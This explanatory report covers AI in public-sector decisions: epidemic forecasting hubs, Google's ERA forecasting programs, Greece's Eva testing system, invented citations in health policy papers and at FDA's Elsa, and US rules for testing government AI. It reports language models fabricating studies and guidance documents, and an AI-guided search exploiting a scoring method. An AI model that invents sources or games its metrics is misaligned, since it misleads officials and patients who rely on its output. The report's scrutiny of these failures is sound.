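Over the 79 weeks that Cramer and colleagues examined, the combined forecast of deaths scored 39% better than a baseline forecast that next week would look like the last one. Nine of the 26 individual models did no better than that baseline. The combined forecast ranked first less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time. That consistency should matter to an agency that must choose a forecast before knowing which one will be right.

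Forecasts of cases were much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million of them and found that only seven teams' models beat the baseline at the state level. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found a milder version of the same weakness in influenza forecasts. All the results in the table come from combined forecasts that teams made before anyone knew the outcome.

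| What the hub forecast | When | Share of 95% ranges that held the true number |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 1 to 4 weeks ahead | 2020–21, all 50 states | 90% |
| Deaths, 1 to 4 weeks ahead | Selected waves in North Dakota and Florida | Under 80% |
| Cases, 1 week ahead | November 2020, as the winter wave began | Under 50% |
| Flu admissions, 1 week ahead | 2022–23 season | 86% |
| Flu admissions, 4 weeks ahead | 2022–23 season | 78% |

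Case forecasts failed again as the Delta and Omicron variants spread, and the CDC stopped posting them in December 2021. In the last set, reported cases fell outside the forecasts' 95% range in most places, even one week ahead.

A hospital that hires enough staff for the upper end of the range should run short in about one week in 40 if the range is sound. If forecasts of admissions failed as the case forecasts did, mostly by being too low, the hospital could run short in about half the weeks of a rising wave.

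Rising waves are hard to forecast because small errors in the growth rate compound. If a hospital admits 100 patients this week, a model that assumes 10% weekly growth will forecast 146 admissions four weeks later. If growth is really 50% a week, there will be 506. Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they follow cases by several weeks, so models can use recent case counts to predict them. Ordinary health statistics contain no similar early sign of a rise in cases.

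The models also tended to predict the end of a rise too late. Lopez and colleagues found that forecasts of a further increase were most common at the peak, when cases were about to fall. A government that followed these forecasts closely could therefore have imposed restrictions too late and then kept them too long.

As with storm forecasts, combining more models cannot remove the errors they share. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines this problem for COVID-19. Models that learn from the same case counts will probably all miss the same turning point. If ten equally good models made independent errors, averaging them would cut the typical error by 68%. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two models' errors, averaging ten would cut it by only 26%, and averaging 100 by 29%.

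Two exceptions suggest that human judgement can help. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, the best forecasts of case numbers came from a combination of three machine-learning models, whose weights the team set by hand each week. But the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so its record doesn't cover the Delta and Omicron waves. In the influenza study, only one model's 95% ranges contained the true number more than 80% of the time while admissions were rising and peaking in the winter of 2022–23, and its name suggests that it relied on human judgement.

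An agency choosing a model to forecast rising waves needs to know how often each model predicted surges that never came, as well as how it scored during past waves as they rose. Cramer and colleagues point out that picking the model with the best score in those periods alone would reward one that predicts a surge every week.

### A language model that reads policies and variant reports

*Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (Du and colleagues, 2025) presents PandemicLLM, which is meant to improve forecasts by adding other information to case counts. According to *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025), its developers turned health policies, genetic data on variants and recent epidemic figures into text prompts. They then trained a language model to predict the trend in each state's hospitalisations one or three weeks ahead, using five categories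 that range from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase.

The idea is sensible, because a report of a more contagious variant may come before any rise in hospital admissions. In *AI tool for forecasting infectious disease risk*, Lauren Gardner, one of the researchers, told BioTechniques that a pressing challenge is to work out what drives surges and build that information into models. But the developers tested PandemicLLM on past data from the pandemic. As with past international crises, a language model may have been trained on text describing how the later waves turned out.

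The model also gives each category a confidence score, and developers can report its accuracy on confident forecasts alone, but that figure can mislead a buyer. Suppose a model makes 1,000 forecasts, is highly confident about 200 of them, and gets 80% of those right. If it gets 45% of the other 800 right, its overall accuracy is 52%. If most of the 200 came from quiet weeks, the 80% is almost no evidence of how well the model forecasts surges. The buyer needs to know how many forecasts passed the confidence threshold, and how many of those came just before a change of direction.

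Even a correct category may be too broad for a hospital to plan with. "Substantial increase" could mean a third more patients or three times as many, which would require different preparations.

### Programs that AI writes

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) instead uses a language model to write forecasting programs. The model drafts a program, the system scores it on data from recent weeks, and a search procedure chooses which versions the model rewrites next. The result is ordinary code that forecasters can read and run.

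In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers tested ERA on COVID-19 admissions from the 2024–25 season. Its average weighted interval score (lower is better) was 26, compared with 29 for the hub's combined forecast. The test used past data, which gave ERA an advantage over the live forecasters.

Hospitals often report late, and agencies revise the figures for weeks. Suppose a state had 100 admissions last week and 120 this week, but only 90 of the 120 have been reported so far. The real rise of 20% looks like a fall of 10%. A program that assumes the same weekly percentage change for two more weeks would forecast 73 admissions from the incomplete figures and 173 from the complete ones. Forecasters can correct for the usual share of late reports, but that share changes around holidays.

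ERA's test used figures available on 1 May 2025, after most of these revisions. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) sorted the forecasts by how much the last available figure later changed, to check how much using the revised figures had helped.

| Later change in the last available figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's score compared with the hub's |
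|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | The same |
| 1–5% | 21% | 8% better |
| 5–10% | 20% | 5% better |
| 10–25% | 22% | 10% better |
| More than 25% | 18% | 31% better |

Nine of 1,430 state-week combinations, the ones with the largest revisions, accounted for 20% of ERA's advantage. Bracher and Funk conclude that the revised data explain virtually all of the advantage. The table supports their conclusion well, since the advantage disappears where the figures hardly changed. Matching the hub would still have been a good result for machine-written programs.

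Live forecasting removes this problem, and ERA did better at it. In the 2025–26 season, Google submitted weekly forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus that fills hospitals in winter. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, report that a combination of AI-written programs consistently matched or outperformed the CDC's combined forecasts for all three diseases. In tests on past data, they also found that measuring forecast errors on a logarithmic scale stopped the system from exploiting the scoring method. On that scale, a forecast that is twice the true number is penalized about the same in a small state as in a large one.

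This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can improve epidemic forecasts, though it covers one season and comes mainly from the developers. Google Research (2026) discloses that Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19, is a consultant on the project. Bracher and Funk, who have no such role, also find the live results convincing. In *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, Dorfman and Brenner (2026) base Google's claim to first place on accuracy averaged over the season. Such an average can hide failures in the few weeks when admissions start to rise, as averages for storm forecasts hid failures to predict rapid intensification.

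### What the CDC uses now

AI-written programs already contribute to official American forecasting. The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists a Google model alongside models from universities, a state health department and the CDC. If the agency combines their forecasts by taking the median, one model can't change the result much, which limits both the benefit and the harm it can do.

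The COVID-19 hub now combines forecasts of emergency visits and hospital admissions, according to CDC's *CFA's Insights for Respiratory Virus Season*. CDC also publishes scenarios, which for 2025–26 included one possible peak in COVID-19 admissions if a variant that evades immunity appeared and another if none did. Scenarios suit this kind of uncertainty better than a single range because a forecaster who doesn't know whether a new variant will emerge can still estimate its effect on admissions if it does.

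Other researchers are trying to detect the start of an outbreak instead of forecasting its size. In *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (2026), Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues combine Google searches with health data and use a vote among several algorithms to predict when an outbreak will begin. They note that American surveillance lags events by one to two weeks. Search data are available sooner, but people also search for symptoms after watching the news, so officials would need to know how often the system raises false alarms.

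All these tools need regular new data. PopHIVE's *What's the latest in respiratory virus trends?* (2025) reported on 31 October that the CDC had paused updates to its figures for hospitalisations, emergency visits and positive tests, and had last updated them on 26 September. A forecasting program can still produce numbers during such a gap, so its output should show the date of the newest data it used.

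### How Eva chose travellers to test

Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020 without enough tests for everyone who arrived, so it used a program called Eva to choose whom to test. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, who built Eva and worked with the Greek authorities, describe it in *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (2021). In reinforcement learning, a program uses the results of its earlier choices to improve later ones.

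1. Travellers filled in a form before they arrived, giving their country and region of origin, age and sex.
2. Eva sorted them into groups. It separated a region or age group from the rest of a country only when test results suggested that the difference mattered.
3. It estimated the infection rate in each group from recent tests at the border. If a group had few results, its estimate stayed close to that of similar travellers.
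4. It assigned most of the next day's tests to groups with high estimated rates, but kept some for groups it knew little about.
5. Laboratories returned the results within about two days, and Eva updated its estimates.

The Greek government also used the estimates to decide which countries' travellers had to show a negative test before departure.

The tests in step 4 for little-known groups are the most important part of the design. In the following invented example, group A has had 1,000 tests and group B only ten. The program adds 50 imaginary tests to each group's record so that a few results don't change its estimate too much. One of the 50 is positive, to match the 2% rate among travellers in general. There is only a 5% chance that a group's true rate is above its "highest plausible rate".

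| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests so far | 1,000 | 10 |
| Positive results | 20 | 0 |
| Estimated infection rate | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Highest plausible rate | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| Tests the next day | 400 | 100 |
| Positive results the next day | 8 | 5 |
| New estimate | 2.0% | 3.8% |

A program that used only the first estimates would send all 500 tests to group A every day and never detect that group B's real rate was 5%. B's ten negative results are weak evidence of a low rate, since a group with a 5% rate has a 60% chance of producing them. If the program used 100 of the tests on B, it would find an average of 13 infected travellers, compared with ten from testing only A. The next day, it could shift most of its tests to B and find up to 25.

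If B's real rate had been 0.5%, the same 100 tests would have found fewer infections than in A. The expected loss is 1.5 fewer infected travellers found that day, which is small compared with the value of learning which case is true.

### How much Eva gained

Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and two to four times as many in peak season. They also estimate that it found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based only on each country's reported cases, deaths or share of positive tests would have.

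Greece did not run these alternatives side by side, so the researchers estimated their results from Eva's records. Suppose Eva tested one in ten members of a group and found three infections. That implies about 30 infections in the whole group, and random tests of 5% of travellers would have found one or two of them. The calculation is reasonable because Eva tested at least some people in many groups, but it is less certain for groups with few tests. An outside team running two methods at the same airports would have produced stronger evidence.

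Even with this gain, Eva could still have missed most infected visitors at the border. If a country has tests for 15% of its visitors, random testing will find about 15% of the infected ones. Eva would find 1.85 times as many, or about 28%, and the rest would still enter.

Rules based on countries' reported figures did worse partly because those figures were poor predictors of infection among travellers. People who fly to a Greek island in August may differ in age, wealth and caution from the population at home. A country that tests few people can also report few cases during a serious outbreak. Eva avoided both problems by using travellers' own test results.

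### Looking only where cases have already appeared

Health departments can make the same mistake within a country if they send tests to the districts that report the most cases. Suppose two districts both have an infection rate of 2%, but the first gets 300 tests and the second gets 100. The first will report about six cases and the second about two. If officials divide each new batch of 400 tests in proportion to reported cases, they will keep giving the first district 300 and the second 100, and a map of cases will appear to justify it.

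Comparing rates instead of totals would correct this, as with damage surveys, but only if both districts test the same kinds of people. If one tests hospital patients and the other screens office workers, the first will have a higher share of positive results even when infection is equally common in both.

Random tests are the best remedy, though they find fewer infections per test. Britain's Office for National Statistics tested randomly chosen households during the pandemic, which gave the government an estimate of infections that did not depend on who came forward for testing. A health department with a small budget could use perhaps a tenth of its tests this way.

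This problem could affect Eva too. Infections could have risen undetected in a group that it had stopped testing, and a traveller infected the day before a test would probably have tested negative. New entry rules could also change who travelled, which would make recent results a poor guide to the next arrivals.

### Forecasts that change what people do

Unlike a hurricane, an epidemic can change in response to its forecast, because people may act on it. If officials announce that 2,000 people a week will need hospital care by the end of the month, some residents will cancel parties and others will get vaccinated. Cramer and colleagues call this a feedback loop. An optimistic forecast can instead prolong a wave, because people who expect it to end may start meeting again.

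The hub asked teams to allow for all such changes, but most models relied on their own assumptions about policy and behaviour, and only seven of the 28 explicitly assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period. When a forecast fails, it can therefore be hard to tell whether the error lay in how the model represented the virus or in how it represented people's behaviour.

This explains much of the difference between Eva and a forecast that leads to restrictions. Eva predicted how many members of a group were infected, and testing people in that group then showed whether the prediction was right. Testing someone could not change whether they were already infected. If Eva predicted five positive results in 100 tests and there was repeatedly only one, the results would show the error within days, and Eva would allocate tests elsewhere.

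Suppose a government closes restaurants because of the forecast of 2,000 admissions, and only 900 patients arrive. The restrictions may have worked, people may have become careful before the order, or the forecast may have been far too high. Officials can't tell which explanation is right, just as they can't tell whether a threat prevented an invasion that never came. It is easier to see that a forecast was too low, because the hospitals fill up, but by then the government can no longer prevent those infections.

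Officials can still make such forecasts easier to check by asking for one with the restriction and one without it, and saving both before they decide. Infected people usually take a week or more to become ill enough for hospital, so a restriction imposed today will have little effect on next week's admissions, and the first week is a fair test of either forecast. For later weeks, officials can compare regions that acted at different times, although some regions may have waited because their outbreaks were milder.

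## Health policy papers that cite studies that do not exist

Health agencies rely on published research when they decide which vaccines to recommend or which drugs to approve. A language model that helps write a policy paper can cite studies that do not exist. In May 2025, a US government report on children's health cited seven studies that do not appear to exist, and there are signs that someone used AI to prepare it. No public evidence shows that an invented study has changed a health recommendation or harmed a patient.

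### How a model invents a reference

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. References are easy to imitate this way because they follow a fixed pattern of authors, year, title, journal and page numbers. If someone asks for a study showing that doctors prescribe too many steroids to children with asthma, the model may produce the name of a researcher who often appears near those words in its training data, a title made of the subject's usual terms, and a journal that publishes such work. Each part is plausible, but no step checks that the paper exists. The risk is greatest on narrow subjects, because references to famous papers appear so often in the training data that the model usually reproduces them correctly.

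In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University says fake citations arise when an author writes down a fact and then asks AI for a source. An AI app Topaz was using to polish a paper added a fake reference, which passed several layers of peer review before an editor caught it.

Connecting the model to a document search removes most of these invented citations. The software finds relevant documents in a library, gives the model their text and requires it to cite them. A simple program can then reject any reference that is not in the library. But the model can still misreport a document, and the search can miss a study that contradicts the ones it found. The CDC uses a tool of this kind. It advises state and local health departments to use one when an expert can validate the answer, but not for comprehensive literature reviews,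 according to FedScoop's *CDC releases AI strategy, guidance with eye toward ‘agentic’ uses*. The limit on literature reviews is sensible because a reader cannot tell from the answer which studies the tool missed.

The documents in the library may also contain invented references. Topaz and his colleagues checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. They found 4,046 references whose titles appeared in none of four large databases, and counted these as fabricated. The rate rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. The rate was 57% higher in review articles, on which clinical guidelines often rely.

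These figures cover only invented references that reached print after authors, reviewers and editors had a chance to remove them, so they do not show how often a model invents a reference when asked for one. The researchers suspect that language models are the cause but do not rule out others, such as businesses that sell fake papers. The rise began in mid-2024, well over a year after ChatGPT's release. Publication delays of 100 to 200 days explain only part of that gap, and authors may also have taken time to adopt the tools.

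### The 2025 report on children's health

The Trump administration had asked the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) commission to investigate the causes of chronic illness. The commission's 73-page report cited 522 studies, according to *RFK Jr.’s ‘MAHA report’ revealed to have cited studies that don’t exist* (Freedman, 2025). Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called the report's science "gold-standard".

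Reporters from NOTUS, a nonprofit news outlet, spent five days checking the citations, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. They searched for the titles, read the journals' tables of contents and contacted the listed authors. NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* describes four of the seven missing studies in detail:

| Cited study | What the report used it for | What the reporters found |
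|---|---|---|
| Keyes, on adolescents' mental health during COVID-19 | Anxiety in adolescents | Keyes did not write it, and the journal issue does not contain it |
| Shah, on drug advertising and ADHD medication | Advertising leads to more prescriptions | The journal does not list it, and the author does not seem to be an ADHD researcher |
| Findling, on advertising psychiatric drugs for young people | The same claim | The journal does not list it, and his university said he never wrote it |
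| Farber, on steroids for children with asthma | Overprescription in 25% to 40% of mild cases | Farber did not write it, and a web search for the title found only the MAHA report |

Three of the four names belong to real researchers in related fields, as one would expect of references from a language model. According to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*, the Washington Post also found that some of the report's web addresses contain a marker people often take as a sign of ChatGPT. The marker is good evidence that someone used ChatGPT to collect sources, but it does not prove that ChatGPT invented these seven.

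White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt blamed "formatting issues". A health department spokesperson said that officials had corrected minor errors and that the report's substance remained the same. Formatting errors can break a link or garble a page number, but they can't explain why a cited paper is missing from the journal and unknown to its supposed author.

The administration removed the seven references, and Kennedy told Congress in June that the mistakes "were corrected within 24 hours". NOTUS later reported that an update had introduced new errors. The quick correction is only partly reassuring, because deleting a reference takes minutes, but checking whether the claim it supported is true can take much longer. Farber, for example, had done similar research, but he said the report's claim would have overgeneralised even those findings.

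### The vaccine committee's slides

In June 2025, slides for the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the outside panel that advises the CDC on vaccines, cited a study that does not exist. Lyn Redwood, a former leader of the anti-vaccine group Children's Health Defense, was due to speak about thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury. Her slides listed it as a 2008 study by Robert Berman in the journal *Neurotoxicology* and cited it as evidence of lasting effects in newborn rats.

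*Presentation for CDC advisers appears to cite nonexistent study* (Tirrell) reports that Berman told CNN the study did not exist, as far as he knew. He had published a paper with a similar title that year, but it was about mice and appeared in a different journal. It found no evidence that thimerosal at vaccine levels affected behaviour relevant to autism. David Boulware, an infectious-disease professor at the University of Minnesota, looked for the study because the slide's conclusion sounded so definite. The CDC replaced the slides the day they were posted, two days before the meeting.

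Nobody has established that AI was involved. Boulware said only that it was possible, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *As CDC vaccine experts debate study data, U fact-checker finds errors* (2025). The reference had the right author and year but the wrong journal and animal, which could be a language model's mistake or a person's faulty memory.

The committee never considered the invented study, but it still voted 5–1, in three separate votes, to recommend that children, pregnant women and other adults seek flu vaccines without thimerosal. About 95% of seasonal flu vaccines already came in single-dose vials, which do not need the preservative. The dissenting member, Cody Meissner, feared that people who could get only vaccines with thimerosal would now refuse them, although influenza was far more dangerous than the preservative.

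### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, launched an assistant called Elsa in June 2025. Elsa runs on Claude, and its tasks include summarising reports of side effects and comparing drug labels.

CNN interviewed six current and former FDA employees about Elsa, the agency's AI tool. Gizmodo reports that three described it as helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said it made up studies. One employee said that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable". NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* describes an FDA reviewer who stopped using Elsa for letters to drug companies that cite FDA guidance, because it invented guidance documents. One invented document was so believable that colleagues searched the agency's network for it.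 *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that other staff found the tool accurate.

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary told CNN that he had not heard those concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. The health department said that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on people who had never used the current version, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). But its spokesperson told NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate", or make things up, and that the FDA had therefore added guardrails, disclaimers and training.

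The agency's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, gave its most specific defence in *FDA* (2025), from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. He said that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when it must cite documents from a library, though it could without one. This could explain why staff had such different experiences. But Walsh's claim is too strong, because Elsa could cite a real document that doesn't support the sentence. The FDA could test the claim by asking Elsa questions whose answers aren't in the library and counting how often it answers anyway.

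None of these accounts links an invented study to a decision about a drug, and they all describe the 2025 version of Elsa. The FDA has since released Elsa 4.0 to all its staff and merged more than 40 data sources into one platform. After that release, the law firm Hogan Lovells wrote that it was still unclear to what extent Elsa might invent citations.

### Comparable cases in 2026

The best-documented official case of 2026 involved South Africa's draft national AI policy rather than a health paper. The government withdrew it in late April after a civil rights group identified at least six of its 67 sources as invented, iAfrica reports. The responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. Invented sources made up about 9% of the total, compared with just over 1% in the MAHA report.

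In September, Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reported that a federal judge had found nonexistent citations behind the US health department's policy on teenage pregnancy. This alone does not show that AI produced them. The link to AI is clearer in a case from November 2025, when a newspaper found fake citations in a 526-page healthcare report that the consulting firm Deloitte had written for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte had used AI, and it reissued the report with corrected citations.

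### From a brief to a patient

For an invented study to harm patients, it would have to pass through several steps:

1. An official or outside speaker cites the study in a brief.
2. An advisory committee accepts the claim and makes a recommendation.
3. The health agency adopts the recommendation in its vaccination schedule or guidance.
4. Doctors and patients follow the guidance.

Even a small effect at the last step could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new guidance leads 1% of 10 million older people to skip a flu vaccine. If 1 in 1,000 of those 100,000 people then died of flu, and the vaccine would have prevented 40% of those deaths, the guidance would have led to 40 deaths.

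A simple check of the sources should catch the error before the committee meets. In both American cases of 2025, however, outsiders found the citations to nonexistent studies, and they could do so only because the government had published the documents. Walsh said that "a lot of eyes" review the FDA's work, but each reader may assume that someone else has looked up the sources. The risk is probably greater in a confidential brief for a minister, because no journalist or professor will see it.

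Nobody knows how often a false study in a brief changes a committee's recommendation, and the thimerosal votes suggest that members may reach the same conclusion without it. Researchers could give several groups of health officials the same practice brief, add an invented study to half the copies, and compare the recommendations.

### Errors that a quick search will miss

Anyone can check in a few minutes whether a study exists. At two minutes each, checking all 522 references in the MAHA report would take about 17 hours. A random sample of 20 would have had only a 24% chance of including any of the seven nonexistent studies, so an agency should check the whole list, preferably with software that searches databases automatically.

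Checking that each study supports the claim takes far longer. At an hour each, it would occupy one person for 13 weeks. NOTUS found several such errors in the MAHA report by asking the researchers whose work it cited:

- The report used a review to argue that therapy alone works as well as psychiatric drugs or better. The review compared antidepressants only with one another and with a placebo.
- It cited a study of college students as evidence about screen time and children's sleep.
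- It gave an 800% rise in antipsychotic prescriptions for children between 1993 and 2009. The study found an eightfold rise, which is 700%, between 1995 and 2005.

There is no evidence that AI made these mistakes. They are more dangerous than an invented study because the reference leads to a real paper, and hurried readers may stop checking once they find it.

An omitted study is even harder to find because it leaves no reference to check. Berman's real paper contradicted the claim on Redwood's slide, but deleting the false reference did not show the committee his findings. To find omissions, an agency needs someone who knows the subject, or a second person who searches for contrary results without having seen the draft.

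### What is known about officials' use of AI

Journalists reported most of these cases, because researchers have published very little about how officials use AI in health decisions. In *Impact, use, and implications of artificial intelligence in public health decision making*, Campbell (2026) searched for studies published between 2014 and 2024. Only seven of the 13,239 records found met the criteria, and all seven were about COVID-19. Five described uses such as contact tracing, quarantine and limits on movement, in China, Malaysia, India and Saudi Arabia. The other two, from Chile and Canada, were about vaccination decisions.

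None of the seven compared decisions made with AI to decisions made without it, or measured whether people's health improved. Several did not explain how the software's output had affected policy. The search covered only publications in English and ended before most of the events described above. Greece's Eva is not among the seven, so they are not a full count of what governments have tried. In a separate article, Campbell notes that evidence on whether digital health tools in general improve health is mixed, and that results are often weak where agencies lack skilled staff and good data.

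The Canadian study is the closest to the cases in this section. Software helped screen the large volume of COVID-19 research and build a collection of papers for the country's vaccine advisers, who used it for guidance on subjects including booster doses and heart inflammation. The papers were real, so the main danger was that the screening would leave out an important one. To save time, only one person reviewed the papers at each stage. The team could have estimated how many relevant papers it missed by having a second person screen a random sample of the rejected ones.

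## Buying and testing these systems: rules, contracts and gaps

Tests such as planting an outdated record, replaying an old fire or swapping two country names can expose a system's weaknesses before a government relies on it, but only if somebody is required to run them. In the United States, federal civilian agencies must test AI whose errors could injure people. The armed forces, which make the least reversible of the decisions described above, are exempt from those rules and have fewer binding rules of their own. Neither set of rules covers counties, which often decide on evacuations.

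### What federal civilian agencies must do

The White House budget office issued the two main memoranda on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, sets the rules for using AI. It defines AI as high-impact when the output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. A system can qualify even if a person makes the final decision.

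Some uses count as high-impact unless an official explains in writing why they should not. These include the safety-critical functions of emergency services, medical diagnosis, and translation that directly informs an agency's decision. The translation category probably covers some of what diplomats do with StateChat.

An agency that uses high-impact AI must take seven steps:

- **Test it before use.** The test must reflect expected real-world results. An agency that cannot see the code can put questions to the system and study the answers.
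- **Assess its impact.** The assessment covers the purpose, the quality of the data and the possible harms. Somebody in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it.
- **Monitor it** for faults, and for changes in the system, the data or the way people use it.
- **Train the operators** to interpret the output.
- **Provide human oversight**, with a fail-safe where practicable.
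- **Offer a human review** and, where appropriate, an appeal to people whom a decision harms.
- **Collect comments** from users and the public.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these steps, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

In the companion memorandum on purchases, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Vought (2025) tells agencies to test sellers' products, as far as practicable, before choosing one. For independent evaluations, an agency must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble real conditions and stay hidden from the seller. Keeping the data hidden is one of the most useful rules in either document, because a company that has seen the test questions can tune its product to them.

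Contracts must also let the agency check performance regularly, for example every three or six months. But the memorandum only encourages agencies to require that sellers restore the previous version when an update performs worse. This requirement should have been mandatory, because an update can make every earlier test result obsolete.

### Where the civilian rules stop

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in M-25-21 if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary. Pilot programmes are exempt if they are small, short and certified by the officer. The memorandum sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, so an agency could keep a risky tool in one for a long time.

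The phrase "a principal basis" leaves a wider gap. A hurricane forecaster who consults six models can reasonably say that none of them is a principal basis for the forecast. An official who reads an AI summary along with two other papers can say the same, even if one sentence in the summary determined the decision. M-25-22 narrows the category further by describing it as AI that serves as "the primary basis" for a decision, although its stated definition is the one in M-25-21. M-25-21 lists AI that "merely informs" a decision among the sources of risk, so the budget office evidently knew that advice can do harm without being decisive, but it did not require tests for such systems.

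This gap probably covered the work of the staff member who collected references for the MAHA report, since a chatbot that finds sources for a policy paper is hardly the principal basis for any decision about a patient.

Neither memorandum binds state or local governments. A county that buys one of the emergency products in the RAND study can therefore skip all seven steps unless its own state or a federal grant requires something similar.

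### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Both memoranda exempt national security systems, which under US law are, roughly, systems that handle classified information or that the government uses for intelligence, weapons or the command of forces. Maven almost certainly qualifies. For these systems, the budget office refers agencies to other policies, including the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

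The 2023 version of the directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the weapons must pass realistic tests. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials both before development and before use.

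The directive covers software that finds and ranks targets when that software is part of a weapon, such as an air-defence battery that ranks approaching aircraft and waits for its operator to choose one. If a planning program ranks 1,000 buildings and an officer then sends the coordinates of one to a ship, the program isn't part of the missile, so the directive may not cover it, even though it could influence far more deaths than the battery's software.

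A looser policy applies to such software. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, among them oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, points out that the memo is not a department instruction. Her team surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results:

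| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Has the team identified risks in using the system in operations? | 6 of 10 had |
| Do the project's requirements match the six tenets? | 4 of 10 said they did not |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system after deployment? | 3 of 10 did not know |

Identifying a risk is a good sign, because a team that finds none may not have looked. Some projects were also at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent 300. The third answer is still worrying, because nobody can plan or budget for monitoring without knowing whether it will happen.

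### Who is left to do the testing

In 2023, the Pentagon division that teaches staff about the tenets had permission to hire ten people. By February 2026, it had filled three of those posts and was unlikely to fill the rest.

The Pentagon's main independent test office has also shrunk. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of new equipment with ordinary troops in realistic conditions and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46. He argued that some of its work was redundant, and the Pentagon expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The Army, Navy and Air Force still run their own trials, but an outside check is valuable because they also want the equipment to enter service.

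The department is still pursuing AI testing. In early 2026 it asked companies for software that could test any seller's model against government-set criteria, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. The request covers tests at secret and top-secret level, and tests of whether people working with AI do better than either alone. That comparison would have been very useful before the Iran campaign, because a model that scores well by itself can still make a team worse if its members stop checking records.

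### The 2027 defence bill

Congress may close the gap around targeting software. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would widen the Pentagon's AI policy. The policy would then also cover software that helps officers to plan operations, develop targets, choose weapons or recommend an attack, or that could "materially influence" any of those steps. This summary comes from the political analyst Hudson, who supports the change but thinks it is too weak. "Materially influence" is a much better test than "a principal basis" because it would cover a program that moved a site from 900th to 50th on a list.

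The effect of the change would depend on the duties the Pentagon attached to it. A system like Maven would need realistic tests and senior approval if the extended policy required them, as Directive 3000.09 does for many autonomous weapons, but little would change if the policy only repeated the six tenets.

Hudson wants Congress to add what he calls a civilian stop rule. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the government would have to suspend the system in comparable missions, start an independent review of the data and approvals, and publicly explain the system's role. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American missiles had hit the Minab school, so such a rule could have taken effect on the first day of the campaign. But planners without Maven would have gone back to the same outdated database. The data review would therefore have saved more lives than the suspension,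 and a rule could reasonably require the review even where commanders keep using the software.

By July, the House and Senate had separate versions of the bill (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include robust limits (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). Negotiations continued in early December, so the extension was not yet law.

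### Europe's rules

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A tool for mapping bomb damage is exempt while only an army uses it, but the act covers the same tool when a civil protection agency uses it to find flooded houses.

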